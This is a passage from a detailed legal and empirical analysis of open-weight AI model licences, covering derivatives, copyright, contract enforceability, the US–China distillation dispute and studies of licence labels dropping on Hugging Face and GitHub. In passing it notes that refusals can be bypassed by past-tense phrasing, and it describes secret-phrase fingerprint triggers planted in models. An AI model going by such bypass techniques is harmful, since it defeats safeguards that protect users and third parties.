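| Llama 4 licence | Derivative, though the licence does not define the term | Name must begin with "Llama" | Derivative, according to Meta's FAQ |

None of the four licences mentions merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. A merged model would almost certainly count as a modification of each original model, or as a work based on it, so its distributor would have to comply with every original model's licence.

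Training on a model's outputs is a harder case. Suppose a company uses an older Gemma model to write 100,000 customer-service conversations, then trains a small model to imitate them. Under Google's terms the small model is a derivative, so the company must pass on the use restrictions even though the new model contains none of Gemma's weights. If the company instead trained a filter that only sorts emails into folders, it could argue that the filter is not a derivative because it was never meant to perform like Gemma. Google's definition of a derivative probably extends well beyond that of copyright law, so Google would have to rely on contract to enforce it.

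Google also states that outputs are not derivatives, so the company that generated the 100,000 conversations can post them online without attaching any terms. Someone else who trains a chatbot on them may create what Google defines as a derivative, but has received neither Gemma nor its licence.

Meta banned training other models on the outputs of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Its licences for Llama 3.1 and later versions allow it, but anyone who distributes the new model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta explains that such a model might not be based on Llama or contain it. Later recipients can see from the name where the model came from, but the distributor doesn't have to give them the licence or the list of forbidden uses.

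### What the licences borrow and what they leave out

The duty to write the restrictions into the next agreement works much like clause 7012 in the Navy radar example. But clause 7012 also makes each contractor pass on the duty to copy it, whereas Google requires the fine-tuning firm to put only the use restrictions into its agreement with the app maker. The app maker's duty to bind its own customers comes instead from Google's terms, which it receives as an attachment and supposedly accepts by using the model. If a court found that the app maker had never accepted those terms, the app maker would not have broken any promise by leaving the restrictions out of its contract with the security company.

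The BigScience and DeepSeek licences come closer to clause 7012. The paragraph that introduces their use restrictions also requires recipients to make their own users comply with that paragraph. The wording arguably lets a distributor copy either the whole paragraph or only the list of forbidden uses, but only copying the whole paragraph passes on the duty to bind the next user.

These licences also leave unclear who can enforce the later agreements. The security company makes its promise to the app maker, and none of the licences requires the app maker to name the original developer as a third-party beneficiary. The EU's standard data-protection clauses do give that status to the people whose data a company transfers.

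Meta's licence is more like copyleft, because each recipient is supposed to deal with Meta directly. Anyone who uses or distributes the model "agree[s] to be bound" by Meta's terms. The licence has a special rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and it exempts people who receive Llama inside a finished product from that rule. They wouldn't need the exemption if the licence did not otherwise apply to them. But Meta's licence lacks the GPL's statement that every recipient automatically gets a licence from the original author. The permission it grants is "non-transferable", and it doesn't mention sublicensing, so later recipients must infer that Meta is offering them the same terms.

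BigScience's licence is clearer on this point. Its contributors grant permission to anyone who exercises the rights in the licence and also allow sublicensing.

The GPL forbids distributors from adding restrictions, but Google lets distributors of its models add any terms that do not conflict with its own. A recipient at the end of a long chain may therefore face restrictions from several companies. Google can also change its list of forbidden uses without republishing the model. A firm that fine-tunes the model and links to Google's policy passes on later changes, but one that pasted the 2024 text into its own licence may leave customers with an outdated list. Defence subcontractors face the same problem when the government suspends a requirement that remains in their contracts.

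### How common use restrictions are

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face, a company that runs the largest public collection of AI models. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues examined about 1.7 million models there, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1 percent had use restrictions and 61.5 percent had open-source licences. The models with use restrictions made up under 5 percent of all those examined.

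The number of restricted models has grown, but their share of licensed models has fallen, so McDuff and colleagues' description of adoption as increasing is true only of the number. In January 2024, they counted 41,700 RAIL-licensed models and 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence, together about 26 percent of licensed models. The 2025 figures imply about 78,000 restricted models, roughly 70 percent more than 16 months earlier, while the total number of licensed models nearly quadrupled.

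*License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a newer count published in spring 2026 by the industry-analysis firm RedMonk, covers about 2.9 million models. It found that almost 70 percent had no licence. More than two-thirds of the rest used a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. The OpenRAIL family ranked third, after the permissive Apache and MIT licences. All these counts depend on publishers labelling their models correctly.

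#### Counting models and counting downloads

A count of models gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a model that millions of people use. Suppose a site hosts 99 image models under RAIL licences, each downloaded 100 times, and one Apache-licensed language model downloaded 100,000 times. RAIL licences then cover 99 percent of the models but only 9 percent of the downloads.

Something similar, though less extreme, happened on Hugging Face. The popular image generator Stable Diffusion originally had a RAIL licence, and enthusiasts published thousands of versions and add-ons for particular artistic styles. In January 2024, RAIL was the second most common type of licence by number of models but only fourth by downloads.

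*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks model downloads over time. Its licence figures cover 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Models with acceptable-use policies received 14.5 percent of this sample's downloads in 2023 and 9.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025. These yearly figures do not support a chart caption in the paper that describes licences with these policies as replacing unrestricted ones.

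The 9.7 percent of downloads cannot be compared directly with the 12.1 percent of models, because Longpre and colleagues include downloads of models with no documented licence. Without those, the restricted share of downloads was about 14 percent in 2025, down from about 21 percent in 2023. So by 2025 use restrictions were about as common among downloads as among models, probably because Llama and Gemma supplied relatively few models but many downloads.

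Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems repeatedly download some old models without doing anything useful with them, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. A company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers adds only one to the total.

### Developers who have dropped the restrictions

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under its restricted licence, but used the MIT licence for R1 a month later. The MIT licence lets people use a model for anything, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with copies. DeepSeek has since released updated versions of V3 under the MIT licence too.

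Google changed its policy in April 2026 by releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), which introduced the first Gemma models, had warned that a lack of restrictions could increase the risk from malicious users. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), argues that developers need clear, familiar terms and does not address the earlier warning. Anyone who distributes Gemma 4 must supply the Apache licence, keep certain notices and mark changed files. The fine-tuning firm could add a surveillance ban to its own version, but Google no longer requires one.

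Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover its medical models, still require distributors to include use restrictions as an enforceable provision.

Meta now uses both approaches. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, under Apache 2.0. Two months later Meta published the weights of a model about 27 times as large under its own Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" and that many developers can use the model for free, but the announcement lists no forbidden uses.

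Other developers, including Alibaba with Qwen and Microsoft with Phi, were already using open-source licences for prominent models by 2025. In guidance accompanying Phi, Microsoft asks users to obey the law and take care with high-risk uses, but does not make this a condition of the licence. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and then back to RAIL. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

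## Whether a model licence binds a recipient who never agreed to it

Suppose the app maker in the surveillance example downloaded its model from a page that never asked it to accept any terms. The original developer can enforce the surveillance ban only if it owns a right in the weights or can show that the app maker accepted the terms in some other way. Henderson and Lemley think most developers will struggle to do either. They argue that American copyright law probably does not protect weights but may still override the contracts developers use instead. They also think that laws against hacking and breaking digital locks help little, and that no contract binds people who receive a model's outputs without having accepted its terms. They welcome this result for terms that keep out competitors, but have mixed feelings about it for terms that prevent harm.

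### Copyright in the weights

American copyright law requires a human author. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, which does not make the person giving the instructions the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley consider choosing training data at least as remote from the finished weights as writing a prompt is from the finished picture.

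The leading case on human authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaves developers some room to argue. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image and named his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the law requires a human author. Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author because he had built and used the system, so the court did not consider it. A model developer would name its engineers as the authors, so a court would have to decide how much human control is enough for authorship.

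The developer would also have to show that weights are more than a functional tool. Copyright does not cover a process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect a long procedure for turning an input into an output. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) also concludes that weights fall outside copyright because they are functional. It relies partly on *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping method did not give the owner control of the method.

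A developer could reply that people cannot read compiled software either, yet a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright covers it. People who download a model also copy the whole file, not just a useful method inside it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This is a good answer on authorship but a less complete one on function, because all software is functional and copyright still protects much of it. The cost of training would not help the developer, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone does not earn a copyright.

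The developer might instead claim that the model's weights are a compilation of its training data. American law can protect a creative selection of material, but Henderson and Lemley see little creativity in collecting whatever is available online and filtering it automatically. A model also rarely resembles its training data closely enough to count as a derivative work. A developer could train a model to memorise text written by its own staff, then claim copyright in the stored text. But that claim would support the writers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books.

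Meta came close to testing the question in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began contesting the notices, so no court ruled on whether Meta held any copyright in the model.

Copyright in the weights would help a developer enforce the duty to pass on the licence, but probably not the surveillance ban, because of the *World of Warcraft* ruling.

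### The code that comes with a model

Developers often publish weights together with a small program that runs them. People write that program, so copyright probably protects it, and a recipient who copies it needs a licence. But weights usually come in standard formats that many other programs can read, so the app maker can delete the developer's code and load the same weights with a free alternative.

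A developer could release its model in an unusual format that only its own software reads. Competitors would probably work out the format and write compatible software, and Henderson and Lemley think American law would let them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google could lawfully copy the parts of Oracle's Java software that let programmers use familiar commands. A licence on the developer's software would therefore bind only recipients who chose to keep using it.

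### Rights in Europe and Britain

European Union law gives the maker of a database a separate right, lasting 15 years, to stop others extracting or reusing a substantial part of its contents. The right requires substantial investment in the database but not creativity, so it might seem useful to a company that has spent millions on training a model.

But weights fit the legal definition of a database badly. A database is a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that investment in creating data does not count, only investment in obtaining, checking or presenting it. Training creates the weights, so investment in training probably does not count. Only people and companies established in the EU can hold the right,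 which excludes many American developers. A carefully assembled training dataset might qualify, but developers do not normally distribute it with the model.

The lack of a database right can make a European contract easier to enforce. *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a flight database that might not have been protected by either copyright or the database right. The Court of Justice held that the EU's database rules do not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, though national law may. American courts may reach the opposite result, because they sometimes treat the lack of copyright as a reason not to enforce the contract. But a developer cannot rely on *Ryanair* against a recipient who accepted no contract.

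British law is unusual in protecting some computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements for creating the work as its author, and a model developer could qualify. The developer would still have to persuade a court that weights are an original literary work or fit another protected category. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection.

#### Claims by authors whose work trained the model

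Two European judgments from November 2025 addressed whether a model contains copies of copyrighted works, but neither decided whether its developer owns the weights. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music-rights society, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which simple prompts had produced almost unchanged. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them.

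A finding that a model contains someone's lyrics gives the lyricist a claim, but it doesn't give the developer a copyright to license, just as a factory that presses unlicensed records gains no copyright by copying the songs. If other courts follow the Munich judgment, a songwriter might be able to stop the fine-tuning firm from distributing a model even though the developer's licence allows it.

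### Agreement at the download

A developer has a much better claim against a company that accepted its terms. Meta and Stability AI have required people to click to accept a licence before downloading some models from their official pages, and American courts generally enforce such agreements. Courts generally refuse to enforce terms that are merely posted elsewhere on a website. Other pages say near a button that continuing means accepting the terms. The Ninth Circuit discussed all three methods in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) and placed this one between the other two in enforceability.

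If the fine-tuning firm clicked "I agree" on the developer's page, it probably has a contract with the developer, because it made promises in return for access to the weights. Failing to read the terms does not release the firm from them.

The app maker's position depends on where it got the fine-tuned model. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that some websites let visitors use a model without showing them any terms. A clause that treats use of the model as acceptance of the licence does little to bind someone who has never seen it.

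Whether a recipient knew the terms can affect whether it is bound by them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company repeatedly looked up data on a website that showed its terms only after each search. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that the company had accepted the terms because it knew them and kept returning every day. A model developer could make a similar argument against an app maker that read the licence and kept downloading new versions from the official page. The developer could also rely on any public statement by the app maker that it uses the model under the licence, as Artifex did against Hancom.

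But the app maker may have taken one copy of the weights from someone else's page. The developer then gave the app maker nothing directly, and if copyright does not protect the weights, the app maker needed no permission to use them. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange. So even an app maker that knew about the surveillance ban could argue that it received nothing from the developer in return for obeying it.

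### When copyright law overrides the contract

Vizio argued against its customer's claim on the ground that federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims equivalent to copyright. The same argument can defeat a developer's contract claim, even if copyright does not protect the material. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has said that preemption extends further than copyright protection itself. The reasoning is that Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, so a company should not be able to restrict them with a standard form contract.

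The appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. The Seventh Circuit is the most favourable to developers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD had sold consumers a database of telephone listings, which copyright probably did not protect, under a licence that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online, and the court enforced the licence against him. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a contract binds only its parties, while "strangers may do as they please". Many other courts have followed the decision.

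*ProCD* is a developer's best precedent against a company that clicked "I agree", since weights are also expensive to produce and probably uncopyrightable. It does not help against anyone else. The judges said the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street, and that was part of their reason for enforcing it against Zeidenberg. A model licence that claims to bind everyone who receives a copy looks much more like a right that only copyright can create.

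The Second Circuit is less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics that Genius does not own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying. The order is not binding precedent, but the court took a similar approach in a published 2019 decision. Henderson and Lemley think the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many AI companies, may be moving in the same direction.

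A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a ruling that other judges do not have to follow. X, the social network, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. Alsup held that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, whether or not they were equivalent to a copyright claim. X had no right to exclude others from its users' posts, and enforcing its terms would have removed the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. He was particularly concerned about standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

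A developer might answer that these cases concern lyrics, posts and other things copyright normally covers, whereas weights are closer to a machine. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that copyright law did not preempt a claim over ideas, because ideas fall outside its subject matter. Henderson and Lemley consider that decision plainly wrong, but their argument that weights are purely functional helps a developer argue that weights fall outside it too.

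#### Which terms are most likely to survive

Preemption threatens some terms in a model licence much more than others. A ban on covert surveillance concerns what the user does to other people, not copying, so it has a good chance of surviving preemption even in the Second Circuit. Alsup also said that copyright law should not preempt state privacy laws, and a surveillance ban serves a similar purpose. Henderson and Lemley want courts to enforce some narrow terms of this kind, but warn that vague ones are vulnerable.

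The duty to attach the same licence to every copy is at greater risk because it controls distribution. Rules about what to call a modified model are also at greater risk. Copyright would treat these terms and restrictions on use the opposite way. A developer that has only a contract may therefore be able to stop its direct customer from spying on people, but not to make that customer bind anyone else.

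McCabe is less inclined to dismiss such contracts. He spent about 20 years negotiating technology deals, and observes that companies already use contracts to control what AI systems learn from their customers' data, which copyright would not let them do. He wants courts to examine these terms closely rather than enforce them automatically or strike them all down. His examples are mostly agreements for hosted services, where the parties deal with each other directly, so they are little help in deciding whether a licence binds a stranger who has a downloaded model.

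### Hacking and digital locks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Companies once used it against visitors who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money, which broke department rules, but he had not exceeded his access because he was entitled to use the database.

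Some scholars argue that a firm that downloads a model and removes its safety training might be gaining what counts as unauthorised access to part of the model. Henderson and Lemley find this far-fetched, since the developer has already given the firm every weight.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break digital locks that protect copyrighted works. A freely downloadable file has no lock, and the developer may have no copyright in it to protect. A developer might argue that a model's refusals are a lock, although users can sometimes bypass them by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that bypassing such safeguards was not circumvention that the Act forbids.

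Laws on computer access are more useful against someone who steals a password than against someone who uses a public download, because the developer cannot accuse the downloader of breaking in. In December 2024, for example, Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to enter its hosted AI service, evade its safeguards and sell access to others.

### Trade secrets and unfair competition

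Trade secret law comes closest to the right a developer wants. It protects valuable information without requiring a human author, and American courts generally do not hold that copyright law preempts it. It can also apply to someone who has no contract with the developer. If an employee stole a model's unpublished weights and sold them to the app maker, the developer could sue the app maker, provided the app maker knew or should have known that they were stolen.

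This protection applies only if the developer takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret and other people cannot easily obtain it. A company that posts weights for anyone to download, with permission to share them, meets neither condition. A click-through licence does not restore secrecy, because it restricts how recipients use the weights, not whom they share them with. A developer could keep the protection by sharing weights only with a few partners under strict confidentiality agreements, but the model would no longer be open-weight.

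Trade secret law can still matter for a model that customers reach only through the developer's servers. It allows reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, and a competitor that learns from a model's answers could argue that it did just this. In response, the developer could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be an improper way to acquire a secret database, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

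Copyright law usually preempts state-law claims for unfair competition when the complaint is about copying, which makes those claims harder to win. Federal regulators do not face that obstacle. Melissa Holyoak, then a Federal Trade Commissioner, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies.

### Bans on training with outputs

Holyoak was describing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Many AI companies forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley consider these the terms that courts are least likely to enforce. The companies generally disclaim ownership of outputs or assign it to the user, so they are in a similar position to Genius, which tried to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius did not own. Agreements not to compete may also breach competition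 law, and California generally refuses to enforce them.

Such a ban also does not bind a rival that finds the outputs online. The AI company might sue the customer who posted them, but its terms generally allow customers to share outputs, and the customer may have no money.

Suing a distiller could also backfire. AI companies have trained their models on text from websites whose own terms forbid it, and they argue in court that copyright's fair use rule allows this. A company that won could strengthen the contract claims of the websites it copied from. If it lost, the judgment could weaken similar terms across the industry.

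As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce such terms. As of early December 2026, none appears to have sued over a model licence or a ban on training on a model's outputs. Microsoft's lawsuit comes closest, but it concerned stolen access.

### The distillation dispute

The AI companies have instead taken their complaints to the public and the government. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs (Just Security). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious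 for a single busy customer.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes how the US government took up the accusation in April. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously.

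In September 2026 America's NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they broke the American companies' terms of use. They allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

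The agencies do not explain in detail how they reached these conclusions, and some of their claims are doubtful. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download under the permissive Apache licence. That licence, unlike the terms for OpenAI's hosted models, does not restrict training on outputs.

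Even if the main accusation is right, a lawsuit would be difficult. Whoever opened a fraudulent account probably accepted the terms, but that may have been an intermediary, whom the AI company would have to link to a Chinese laboratory. The company would then have to overcome any preemption defence, prove how much money it lost and collect that money from a company in China.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to take three immediate steps: detect suspicious accounts, share information about them with other providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. None of these steps is a lawsuit, and a company can take them without proving that anyone accepted a contract. But it can do so only while the model runs on servers where it can monitor requests. The developer in the surveillance example has published its weights,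 so it cannot see the app maker's requests or change the model's answers.

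## How often licence terms survive when models are copied and modified

The developer of an open-weight model can at least look at what other people publish. When the fine-tuning firm in the surveillance example uploads its version to Hugging Face, it can enter a licence label, such as "gemma" or "apache-2.0", and the name of the base model. Researchers have collected this information for millions of models and compared each model's label with its base model's.

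A mismatch may be relabelling, or republishing a model or its derivative under a different licence from the one it came with. If the fine-tuning firm relabels an older Gemma model as Apache-2.0, the app maker sees a licence that allows any use. Google's terms may still bind the firm, but the app maker has no reason to look for them.

### From one model to the next

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it. The licence changed in 14.98 percent of those links, or about 48,000.

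They then checked whether licences tended to change in one direction. For each pair of common licences, they counted which one more often replaced the other, then looked for the order in which as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one. Random changes would fit any order about half the time, but the best order fitted 84 percent of them. Gemma's terms came first, followed by two Llama licences and two from the RAIL family, while most permissive and copyleft licences came later. When publishers replaced Gemma's terms, they most often chose the permissive Apache-2.0 or MIT licence.

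The 15 percent figure is an average over all licences, most of which are permissive ones that publishers have little reason to change, so it does not measure how often use restrictions are lost. It also includes changes that break no rule, since anyone may add restrictions to their own version of an Apache-licensed model. The rate for Gemma and Llama derivatives alone is probably higher.

An earlier study, *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024), found more licence changes. It used data on 760,460 models, collected in July 2024, and found that the licence differed in 66,460 of 274,104 parent-child pairs, or 24 percent. The study's map of models has only 126,320 links, so the 274,104 pairs probably include datasets or count some links more than once.

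The two studies' results are closer than they look. In 29 percent of the differing pairs, only the parent had a licence, and in 16 percent, only the child did. Pairs with two different declared licences make up 13 percent of the total, close to the 15 percent Laufer and colleagues found.

Some of the changes are only changes of label. The label went from "other" to "llama3" in 1,720 pairs and from "llama3" to "other" in 1,083. Stalnaker and colleagues found that some publishers choose "other" for models under the Llama 3 licence, so the terms in many of these pairs may be identical. More suspiciously, in 11,001 pairs a model under a noncommercial licence had a child under Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use. The child's publisher had no right to allow that use unless the parent's owner agreed.

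Longer chains are less likely to keep the same licence throughout. The median chain in the 2024 data had four models and three links. If each link had an independent 24 percent chance of a licence change, 44 percent (0.76³) of such chains would keep one licence throughout. The real chains roughly fit this estimate, since at least half contained two or more licences, counting a missing licence as a licence.

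Publishers who keep the correct licence label may still neglect the licence's duties. The Llama 3 licence requires the name of a derived model to begin with "Llama 3". Of 3,335 models with the Llama 3 label, 473 (14.2 percent) had names beginning with "llama3". The count seems to have missed names beginning with "Llama-3", which arguably comply, so the true share that complied may be much higher. But 914 of the models (27 percent) did not have "llama" in their names at all.

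### From a model to an application

Three studies led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada trace models into software on GitHub. In the first, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues selected 9,112 popular models and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They checked that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. They then used a scanner to identify the licences in each project's licence and notice files, and a set of rules to compare those licences with the model's.

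The researchers could identify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. They found a conflict in 128,568 of these, or 35.5 percent. A few of the conflicts, such as 2,117 cases in which a public-domain project used a permissively licensed model, do not fit the researchers' summary, which describes them all as applications replacing restrictive clauses with permissive terms. In 109,214 of the conflicts, or 30 percent of all links, a permissively licensed application used a model under an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL licence. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application that also had one.

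The 35.5 percent depends heavily on the rules Jewitt and colleagues used. For the same stage, the European Commission's compatibility table gave a rate of 3.2 percent, and a table from an earlier academic study gave 1.1 percent. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the Commission's table ignores the special terms of AI licences. Their own rules assume that an application must include the licence of any model it uses under such terms.

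That assumption is questionable, because many of these projects probably contain no weights. A programmer can publish a line of code that makes the user's computer download the model from Hugging Face, which displays the original licence label. The BigScience licence requires people to pass on its restrictions when they distribute the model, but this programmer arguably has not distributed it. The app maker in the surveillance example has, under Google's older terms, because they count a hosted service as distribution. The 35.5 percent therefore measures how often an application's licence files omit terms the researchers expected to find. The share of programmers who broke a licence could be much lower.

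Most of the conflicts would be easy to fix. The researchers' prototype tool found at least one suitable licence for the application in 86.4 percent of cases. This suggests that the developers could have met the model's terms but had not checked them.

The group's most recent study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traces 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. AI-specific licence labels survived only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model under a RAIL licence, 314 had dropped the label. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time.

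The contrast partly reflects how common permissive licences are. They made up about 91 percent of the licences in GitHub projects in the 2025 study, so an application built on an MIT-licensed model will usually have a permissive licence even if its author never looked at the model's terms.

A fairer test is whether applications use a type of licence more often when their model has the same type. Copyleft licences made up 6.3 percent of all project licences in the 2025 data, but 25.3 percent among applications that used copyleft models. AI-specific licences made up 0.2 percent overall and 0.4 percent among applications that used models with such licences. Programmers who choose a copyleft model may already favour copyleft, so the model's licence may not have caused the difference. There is hardly any sign that AI-specific licences influenced programmers' choices.

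### When the only duty is to keep a notice

Programmers might drop use restrictions because they object to them or find them hard to apply. Permissive licences are a useful comparison because they require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notices with each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In the 28,724 chains where all three parts had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD label, it checked the files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

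| Type | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from the label of 95.8 percent of the models. Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers on Hugging Face had both the licence text and a notice.

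A missing file is not always a breach, because a company does not need permission to publish a model it owns. But the recipients then have no licence text or notice to pass on.

The researchers therefore also looked at the few models that did include both. Among 2,104 links from these models to applications, the application kept the model's copyright notice in 121, or 5.75 percent. The search required an exact match apart from punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed reworded notices. Applications that only download the model when they run may also not be required to include the notice. Even so, programmers who usually document their own licence correctly rarely do so for the models they use.

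Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two sites explains part of the difference. GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model's page. A label is easy to search for, but it is not copied along with the weights.

### What public records leave out

These studies cover only what people choose to disclose. Stalnaker and colleagues found that 37.8 percent of models declared a licence in a form software can read, and that 83.5 percent recorded no link to any other model. The first figure slightly understates the share of models with a licence, because they found one elsewhere, usually on a linked GitHub page, for 16 of the 100 most downloaded models without such a declaration.

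Some of the unlinked models are independent, but others have parents that nobody recorded. The researchers checked 187 of the most popular models by hand and found eight that were compressed versions of other models. None of the eight had its base model recorded in the proper field. Other entries were wrong, including 675 that listed a model as its own parent.

Someone who copies a Gemma model to get rid of its terms has a reason to leave the base-model field blank. The studies therefore probably miss much of the deliberate relabelling and mostly record carelessness by people who disclosed their sources. The chains that start from a dataset are even less representative, because only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face name their training data.

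None of these studies covers private use. The app maker in the surveillance example keeps its code on its own servers, so it would not appear in them. Companies with legal departments may treat licences more carefully than hobbyists do, but may also have more to gain from ignoring them.

A changed label also does not prove that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose. A student could relabel a Gemma derivative as MIT and use it to write recipes, and the security company could use a model to follow people even if every firm before it had passed on the licence correctly. The studies measure how often a recipient is likely to miss the prohibition, which is only one part of leakage.

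### Why scanners cannot find forbidden uses

A licence scanner matches text, so it can easily report a missing licence file, but it has no text to match when the breach is something a person does with the model. For example, the same line of code can load a video model to count shoppers or to track one of them home. The two uses differ in the camera footage and the user's purpose, which the code doesn't contain.

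McDuff and colleagues make this point about behavioural restrictions in general. They recommend giving the public a place to report violations, much as open-source programmers already discuss suspected breaches in online forums. But a person who discovers that a company is following her will rarely know which model its software uses. A developer that receives her complaint must establish that the model is its own before it can rely on its licence.

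### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model even after someone has changed its name and licence. The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* distinguishes model fingerprints from text watermarks, which trace what a model has written.

A developer can insert a fingerprint into a model before releasing it. The simplest method is to train the model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspected copy. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a less conspicuous method and applies it to four open-weight models. The developer trains the model on some ordinary text and later looks for a trace of that training in the probabilities the model gives to words. Neither method helps with a model that is already public, because the developer cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

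Other methods use patterns already in the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) proposes a statistical signature meant to survive further training. According to its analysis, Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied this. Even if the analysis is right, it shows only where the model came from. Alibaba had released that version of Qwen under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could have used it for anything, provided it kept the required notices.

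This kind of test requires the suspected model's weights, so it could expose the fine-tuning firm, which publishes its model, but not the app maker, which keeps its copy on a server.

#### Identifying a model from its answers

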